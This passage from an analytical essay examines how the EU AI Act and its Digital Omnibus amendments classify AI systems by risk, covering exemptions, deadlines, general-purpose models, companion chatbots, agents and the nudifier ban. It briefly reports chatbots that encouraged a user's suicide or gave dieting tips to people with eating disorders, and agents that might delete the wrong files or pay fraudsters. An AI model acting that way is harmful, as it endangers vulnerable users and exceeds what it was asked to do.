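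Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before selling the system, they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasons. The Omnibus kept this registration duty but removed two items from the information providers must enter. Without registration, authorities would find it harder to identify providers who had wrongly exempted themselves.

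The CV-ranking tool is not exempt, so its provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records, design it for human oversight and meet the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15. Before selling the tool, the provider must also assess whether it complies, declare that it does and register it. The employer has lighter duties, such as telling applicants about the AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

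An employer can take on the provider's duties without developing a model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds an agent to sift CVs. The company may have bought a general-purpose model for the agent, but it has given that model a high-risk purpose.

### Why the four-tier pyramid misleads

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, shows the law as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. "Limited risk" usually refers to systems with transparency duties, and the bottom level covers all other systems. The pyramid suggests that each system belongs to exactly one level, just as a closed-set classifier assigns each input to one class.

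A system can be subject to more than one set of duties. If the CV-ranking tool also interviews applicants through a chatbot, it is still high-risk, and applicants must also be told that they are dealing with AI. If it generates a synthetic video of an interviewer, the provider must mark the video as artificial in a machine-readable form. Both of these duties come from Article 50, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

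Two high-risk systems can also have very different duties under the Act, depending on which section of Annex I covers the product. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the EU writes similar requirements into those products' safety laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a factory robot with an AI safety component can still be high-risk, but most of its duties will come from machinery law. The Commission must add the AI requirements to that law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

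The pyramid also leaves out *general-purpose AI models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the law regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, whatever customers use the model for. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models.

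Providers of models with *systemic risk* have heavier duties. Article 51 of the Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Agent Liability EU, a website about the Act. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach that threshold in about 12 days. Providers of these models must also report serious incidents and cooperate with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

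Like the detection scores covered earlier, the threshold test compares a single number with a cut-off. The number is easy to calculate, but it only measures the resources that went into a model. Harm also depends on what the model can do and how people use it. A small model trained for a dangerous purpose could stay well below the threshold.

Both tracks apply when a company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose model. The model's provider has duties for the model, and the tool's provider has high-risk duties for the tool. If one company makes both, it has both sets of duties. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would then supervise the tool as well as the model.

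### Later dates and a new definition of "safety component"

The Act's rules take effect in stages. The Omnibus moved the two high-risk dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with extra time for marking content from some existing systems |
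| Ninth ban, which the Omnibus added | 2 December 2026 | None |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products and safety components in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

In December 2026, the CV-ranking tool is in the high-risk category, but its provider's duties don't yet apply. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

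Some tools may avoid the duties for much longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a type and model counts as on the market once its first unit is. If the provider lawfully sells one copy of the CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements. A provider that regularly improves its tool is more likely to lose this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

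The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a *safety component*, which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, efficiency or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

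The narrower definition may affect fewer products than it appears to, because it keeps the test based on failure. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, written before the EU published the new definition, describes an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its provider may describe it purely as an energy saver, but it would still be a safety component under the new wording, because its failure could make the appliance produce carbon monoxide or explode. The Commission's draft already excluded most smart-home devices whose failure only causes discomfort or higher bills.

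Under a further amendment, outside assessments required for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer count towards classifying a product's AI as high-risk.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and that the Omnibus postponed them without correcting this.

### Fixed lists or individual assessment

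Instead of using the closed list in Annex III, the EU could have required someone to assess the risk of each system individually. The European Commission defends the list as a way to keep the rules targeted and spare most systems in the eight areas unnecessary burdens. It also expects a system to have the same category in every member state.

Lists also have practical advantages. A provider can work out a tool's category before launch, when there is no data on the harm it causes. Two companies selling the same kind of tool get the same category, even if one has better lawyers or a more lenient regulator. Enforcement is cheaper because an authority can check a provider's documents against the list without having to prove that a particular tool is dangerous.

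But a list makes regulation predictable only if people agree on what its entries mean. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III alone is nearly 150 pages long. Legislators also changed the definition of "safety component", partly because providers could not tell whether the old one covered their systems.

The case for assessing systems individually is that a system's intended use is only a rough guide to the harm it may do. A bakery that ranks six applicants for a weekend job and a national employer that ranks 50,000 applicants a year may use the same tool. If the tool is biased, the employer could exclude far more people than the bakery, but both uses fall into the same category. Assessors could consider the number of people affected, the tool's error rate and whether applicants can appeal. Individual assessment might also answer part of Raposo's complaint about overregulation by exempting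 systems that turn out to be harmless.

The Commission accepts some of this reasoning and describes the exemptions in Article 6(3) as a source of "case-specific proportionality". But the exemptions depend on the kind of task a system performs, so they are closer to a second list than to an assessment of each system's risk. A provider can't obtain one by showing that its ranking tool is accurate and fair.

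Individual assessment is better than the list only if assessors can tell harmful systems from harmless ones at a reasonable cost. Suppose 1,000 CV-ranking tools are on sale and 300 of them are harmless. The list imposes the full duties on all 1,000. Individual assessment could spare the 300, but someone would have to examine all 1,000 to find them. If the assessors wrongly cleared a tenth of the 700 harmful tools, 70 would escape the duties. Providers know their tools best, but they also gain most from a low rating, so leaving the assessment to them would probably let more harmful tools escape.

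A list seems the better choice for a use as common as CV ranking, where the harms are fairly well understood. Individual assessment is more useful for rare or new uses, where legislators have little experience to base a category on and there are fewer systems to examine.

The Act also lets the Commission add types of use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, if they meet the Act's conditions. The Commission reviews the list every year, and an addition takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. One assessment then covers every system with that use, but providers of a system with a new type of use have no high-risk duties under Annex III until the Commission notices that use and adds it.

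## AI systems that the fixed risk categories fail to capture

A rule written in general terms can't settle every case in advance. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of law. His example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) was a rule banning vehicles from a park. Cars, buses and motorcycles are clear cases that the people who wrote the rule had in mind, but they probably never thought about an electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why such gaps are unavoidable. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and until a new case comes up, they haven't decided how to weigh the park's quiet against a child's fun. Someone then has to make that choice when the case arises.

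A list makes more cases clear but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the park bans cars, lorries and motorcycles that arrive after 1 January. This rule can fail in four ways:

- No category fits. A delivery drone matches nothing on the list.
- The nearest category fits badly. A golf buggy is something like a car, but rules written for cars don't suit it.
- The list catches something harmless. Hart's critic Lon Fuller gave the example of a military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial.
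- Something on the list escapes. A noisy motorcycle that arrived in December can stay.

The EU's AI Act has examples of all four, but some of its gaps are unrelated to open texture. *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (Wachter, 2024) notes that Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, omits recommender systems, pricing algorithms, consumer chatbots and most of finance. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) points out that the Act doesn't apply to military systems. Recommender systems and military drones were both familiar when the EU drafted the Act, so it left them out by choice.

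### General-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted systems mainly by intended use. This suits a tool built to rank job applicants, but not a large language model, which can also summarise contracts and write poems.

Such a model could fit into the draft in two ways, and neither worked well. If it counted as high-risk only once somebody put it to a listed use, its developer would have no high-risk duties, even though only the developer knew how it was trained. The alternative was to count it as high-risk because somebody might put it to a listed use, but then its developer would have to meet the requirements for hiring, policing and border control all at once.

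The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the question urgent, and legislators created a separate category for general-purpose models. The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the draft Act. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Act's text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

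Ebers objects that the new category contradicts the idea of regulating by risk, because a developer can't foresee, assess and reduce the concrete risks of a model that other companies will use for their own purposes. Ebers accepts that developers should document what a model can and can't do so that those companies can meet their own duties, but thinks the Act requires more.

Companies that modify general-purpose models have a related problem. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on interviews with companies and civil society groups about the Act. Several companies were unsure who is responsible after *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). Beyond a certain amount of extra training, the company that fine-tunes a model takes on duties as its provider. BMW pointed out that only the original developer can fulfil some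 of these duties, such as having a strategy for complying with copyright. The separate category for general-purpose models therefore settled whether to regulate them, but it created a new boundary between original and modified models.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. Cabral's *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* lists every use in Annex III, and companionship is not one of them. The table shows how the closest provisions would apply.

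| Provision | Does it cover a companion chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation (Article 5) | Only if the chatbot uses manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm |
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 5) | Only if it exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| Emotion recognition (Annex III) | Only if it infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice |
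| Essential services (Annex III) | No, because the listed uses are public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | Possibly, if it is part of a toy or a medical device |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Yes, users must know that they are dealing with AI |

An ordinary companion app that exchanges text messages is therefore not high-risk. If its provider adds a feature that detects sadness in the user's voice, the app probably becomes high-risk as an emotion recognition system. But users can also tell the text version that they are sad. The legal difference depends on the kind of data, which has little to do with how attached or dependent the user becomes.

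The same chatbot could also change category if it were built into a doll. It could be high-risk as a safety component if its failure could endanger a child's health and safety and toy law requires an outside body to assess the doll. During the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to move toys and other products out of the Act's direct reach. In Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli warned that, under this change, nobody could hold a manufacturer accountable for a doll that told a child to do something harmful until the EU updated its toy law. The final text made the change only for machinery.

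The remaining duty is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Wachter considers this too weak, citing reports of chatbots that encouraged a user to take his own life or gave dieting tips to people with eating disorders. A person who has chosen an AI companion already knows what it is, so telling them gives little protection.

Ebers, who mostly criticises the Act for regulating too much, finds a similar gap. Robots that talk with elderly people in care can affect their mental health, but many are neither medical devices nor on the Act's list. Companion chatbots are therefore a good example of a system that fits no category. The two critics agree about such gaps even though they disagree about much else in the Act.

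### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. The user sets the goal, and the agent works out many of the steps. This makes agents hard to classify under a law that categorizes systems by the purpose their provider intended.

Suppose a small firm tells a general office agent to find a bookkeeper. The agent posts an advertisement, receives 60 applications and sends the firm a shortlist of five. Annex III lists evaluating candidates as a high-risk use, but the provider didn't design the agent for hiring, and the firm never asked for software to rank candidates.

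The Act still determines who has the high-risk duties. Unless the provider consistently excludes hiring, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat it as an intended use, and the provider would have those duties. If the provider excludes hiring, Article 25 can pass them to a company that changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The bookkeeper's employer might then have to meet requirements written for software developers, perhaps without knowing that the agent had ranked the applicants.

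The high-risk requirements are written for providers who can test a system for a known purpose before selling it, but the provider of a general agent can test only a sample of the tasks that users will set. The rules for deployers don't make up for this in private life because they exclude personal, non-professional use, so a family that uses such an agent to choose a nanny has no duties as a deployer.

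Agents can also do damage in ways unrelated to any listed use. An agent that tidies a company's files might delete the wrong ones, and one that pays invoices might send money to a fraudster. Unless the files or payments belong to a listed activity, such as running a power grid, these agents are not classified as high-risk. The developer of the underlying model has duties for the model, but they don't cover every way a customer might connect it to files and bank accounts.

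Hacker and colleagues would rely on the EU's medical device law for medical agents, instead of the Act's general requirements, because that law already has procedures for clinical evaluation and for monitoring products after sale. That could work for an agent with a defined medical purpose, but it would not help with the office agent, which belongs to no particular sector.

### Harmless systems on the list

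Annex III includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, at every level of education. Read literally, this covers an app that tests a class of eight-year-olds on spelling and chooses each child's next exercise. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks probably doesn't apply, because choosing exercises from a child's results is likely to count as profiling, which rules out every exemption. The app's provider would then have the same duties as a provider of software that decides who gets into university. An identical app sold only to parents for use at home would not be on the list, because the education category applies to educational institutions.

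Ebers gives the examples of tools that find duplicate records or improve the wording of a text. These can qualify for an exemption, but the provider has to show that they do and document why. Ebers attributes these results to the way the EU wrote its list of high-risk uses. The Act sets criteria for adding new uses, such as whether a use has already caused harm, but no official document explains how legislators applied these criteria to the original list. The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on public consultations, some of which used closed questions with suggested answers.

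CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported Ebers' paper, which is a reason to read the paper's conclusions about overregulation with some care. But anyone can check that the explanation for the list is missing. The EU did not justify the list well, though the listed uses may still be risky. If legislators had waited for good statistics on biased hiring software, many applicants would have suffered from the bias first.

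Ebers also objects that the Act considers risks without weighing them against benefits. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh a remaining risk. For example, an AI system whose reasoning doctors can't fully follow might still be worth using because it finds more tumours. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument.

The heavier the duties, the more it matters that the list includes harmless systems. If the duties are as excessive as Raposo argues, listing a harmless system imposes a large and needless burden. Lighter duties would reduce that burden without changing the list. In Hacker and colleagues' interviews, the online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of one assessment under the Act repeated what German banking rules already require. Removing such duplication would help even providers whose systems belong on the list.

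### Escaping through an exemption

The 2021 draft classified every system with a listed use as high-risk. The exemptions for limited tasks came later, and the European Parliament's legal office criticised them during the negotiations. Wachter calls them a loophole because their wording is vague and providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. A provider can start selling a system as soon as it finishes its assessment, without waiting for anyone to check it.

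The assessments are not public, and Wachter doubts that national authorities have the time and staff to check many. A civil society group that Hacker and colleagues interviewed raised the same concern about courts, where a provider might argue that its tool only prepares material for a judge. A summary of case files may look preparatory but still determine which facts the judge notices.

Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, so most tools that score individual applicants, borrowers or pupils stay in the high-risk category. The exemptions are riskier for tools that process documents or past decisions, because a provider can more easily argue that these tools don't evaluate people.

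### Escaping through a date

Article 111 of the Act offers a simpler exemption. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, later units of the same design are exempt if one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, which is 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III.

Caroli told Soares that a hiring system launched before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those systems would otherwise be subject to the most requirements.

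The postponement gave companies 16 more months to use this gap. If they launched ten new hiring tools a month, about 160 more would qualify.

The exemption for older systems has limits. The bans in Article 5 apply whatever a system's launch date, and systems for public authorities are exempt only until August 2030. Cabral also expects many systems to change significantly in the normal course of business, which would end their exemption. But it may be hard to tell whether a change is significant. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu clearly isn't, and adding video interviews to a CV tool probably is. Retraining the tool on another year's applications could be argued either way.

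The rule also gives providers a reason not to improve old systems. If a redesign would make a hiring tool less biased but subject it to the full requirements, keeping the old design may be cheaper. Requiring all existing systems to comply by a set date would remove this incentive, but it would also force some companies to rework or withdraw products they launched lawfully.

### Nudifier tools, from first harm to ban

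A *nudifier* turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic fake nude. Before 2026, neither the bans in the AI Act nor the uses listed in its Annex III specifically covered such tools. The closest provision was the duty to mark synthetic images as artificial. A correctly marked fake nude would have met that duty and still humiliated the person in it. Other laws, including criminal law, could apply to people who made or shared the pictures, but the Act did not stop companies from selling the tool.

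The table sets out how the ban came about.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | An app called DeepNude goes on sale, and its developer withdraws it within days |
| September 2023 | Families in Almendralejo, Spain, report fake nudes of local schoolgirls |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act without a ban on nudifiers |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, also without a ban |
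| Around New Year 2026 | Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, create sexualised images of real women and children |
| March 2026 | The Council and the European Parliament each add a ban to their negotiating positions |
| July 2026 | The EU publishes the final law |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban takes effect |

In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law firm Cuatrecasas traces the ban to those March positions. Ireland had already supported a ban in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected from member states in February.

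The ban came nearly seven and a half years after DeepNude, more than three years after the reports from Almendralejo, and about 11 months after the Grok scandal. Most of the delay came before legislators tried to address nudifiers in the Act. Once they did, they moved quickly, partly because the Omnibus was already under negotiation and had to pass before August 2026. Cabral mentions another narrow amendment, to the EU's Cybersecurity Act, that took more than a year and a half from proposal to approval. Without a suitable law already in progress, the nudifier ban might have taken at least as long.

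The new ban also departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose. It applies to providers if the tool is meant to produce such images, or if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law even if it never wanted anyone to make nudes with the tool. A company or other deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make such material.

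The new category also has an open texture. It covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, made without that person's explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material. The ban on non-consensual images excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Many of the Grok images put women in bikinis, so some of the pictures that led to the ban would probably fall outside it.

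Safeguards will also be hard to judge. According to Soares, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected during the negotiations that the drafts did not specify how effective safeguards had to be. It also warned that checking consent could create privacy risks. The examples in the final preamble include filtering training data, refusing certain requests and acting on reports of misuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Because that standard will change with the technology, it is harder to evade than a fixed list of measures but also harder to apply.

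### How the Act takes in new cases

The EU can update the categories in several ways. The quicker ones can change less.

| Method | What it can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | How people interpret the existing categories | Not binding |
| Commission decision on exemptions (Article 6) | The conditions for exempting a listed use | Can't add a new use |
| Commission decision on uses (Article 7) | The uses listed in Annex III | Only within the eight existing areas |
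| Periodic review (Article 112) | Nothing directly, but it can lead to proposals | A report on new areas is due only by August 2028, then every four years |
| New legislation | Anything in the Act | Slow, and may reopen other disputes |

Article 7 allows a use to be added to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the annex's eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. New software for managing employees could meet both conditions. A companion chatbot could be just as dangerous but fail the first condition, because companionship is hard to describe as education, employment or an essential service. Classifying all companion chatbots as high-risk would therefore probably require new legislation.

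Cabral regards this as the main weakness of the procedure and proposes replacing the closed list with a test. Each provider would assess its system's effects on fundamental rights, and the result would determine whether the system is high-risk. Systems whose uses are now listed in Annex III would count as high-risk unless they met the current exemption conditions. The provider of a companion chatbot would then have to consider the chatbot's risks from the start, without waiting for legislators to add such systems to a list.

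One objection to the test is that providers would clear their own products. Cabral replies that the presumption for listed uses would keep today's level of protection, and that a provider who finds a risk has a reason to reduce it. This partly answers Wachter's concern about self-assessment, because the test would add duties for unlisted systems without weakening those for listed ones. The test would still work poorly for companion apps unless an authority checked some of the assessments, since a provider's income may depend on the attachment that makes the product risky. Wachter would instead extend the bans and add more high-risk categories, which would give clearer rules but would not cover new products that the categories didn't foresee.

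Hacker and colleagues found differing views of the problem in 15 interviews, which they held in September and October 2025 and followed with a workshop. Companies generally supported regulation by risk but found the categories hard to apply. Empion, a recruitment technology company, argued that a system's risk depends on how people use it, which nobody can fully judge in advance. Civil society groups worried more that unclear boundaries would let providers choose a convenient category. Some participants wanted extra levels between limited and high risk, but Michael Kolain, from a German digital rights organisation, thought these would only add complexity and uncertainty.

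Some companies wanted the law to change faster, and one complained that a new model appears every two months. Faster updates would not suit everyone, because a company that takes two years to develop a product needs to know which rules will apply when it is finished. The interviews, from a study supported by the German AI Association, show the range of opinion but not how common each view is, because the researchers chose participants for variety.

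The United States has relied more on discretion and has no federal equivalent of Annex III. President Biden's 2023 executive order told agencies to evaluate dangers such as the use of AI to develop weapons, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026, federal officials handled frontier models, the most capable ones, largely case by case. Officials who don't need a matching category before they act can respond to a new danger much faster than the EU did to nudifiers. But developers can't check a list to find out what the government will require, and it is harder to tell whether officials are treating competitors equally. Officials may also overlook some dangers or choose to ignore them.

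### The comparison with a closed-set classifier

Like a closed-set classifier, the Act can produce a result that hides the fact that a case is new. A spam filter and a text-based companion chatbot both fall outside the high-risk category, much as the cat-or-dog network can give a dog and an aeroplane the same confidence. Providers must register a listed system that they consider exempt, but not a system that was never on the list, so the EU's database won't show how many unfamiliar products are in the residual class. What happens to these products depends on the default treatment, as it did for objects that Uber's software labelled "other", and the Act's default imposes few duties. The Act differs from a classifier in how its categories can be corrected. Victims, journalists, companies and courts can point out that a legal category fits badly, and legislators can amend the law, as they did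 for general-purpose models and nudifiers. A trained classifier can't review its own categories or add a new one. A developer can retrain it with new classes, but only after a person has noticed the problem. Legislators can also leave a system in the residual class on purpose, because they consider it harmless or think that another law deals with it better.
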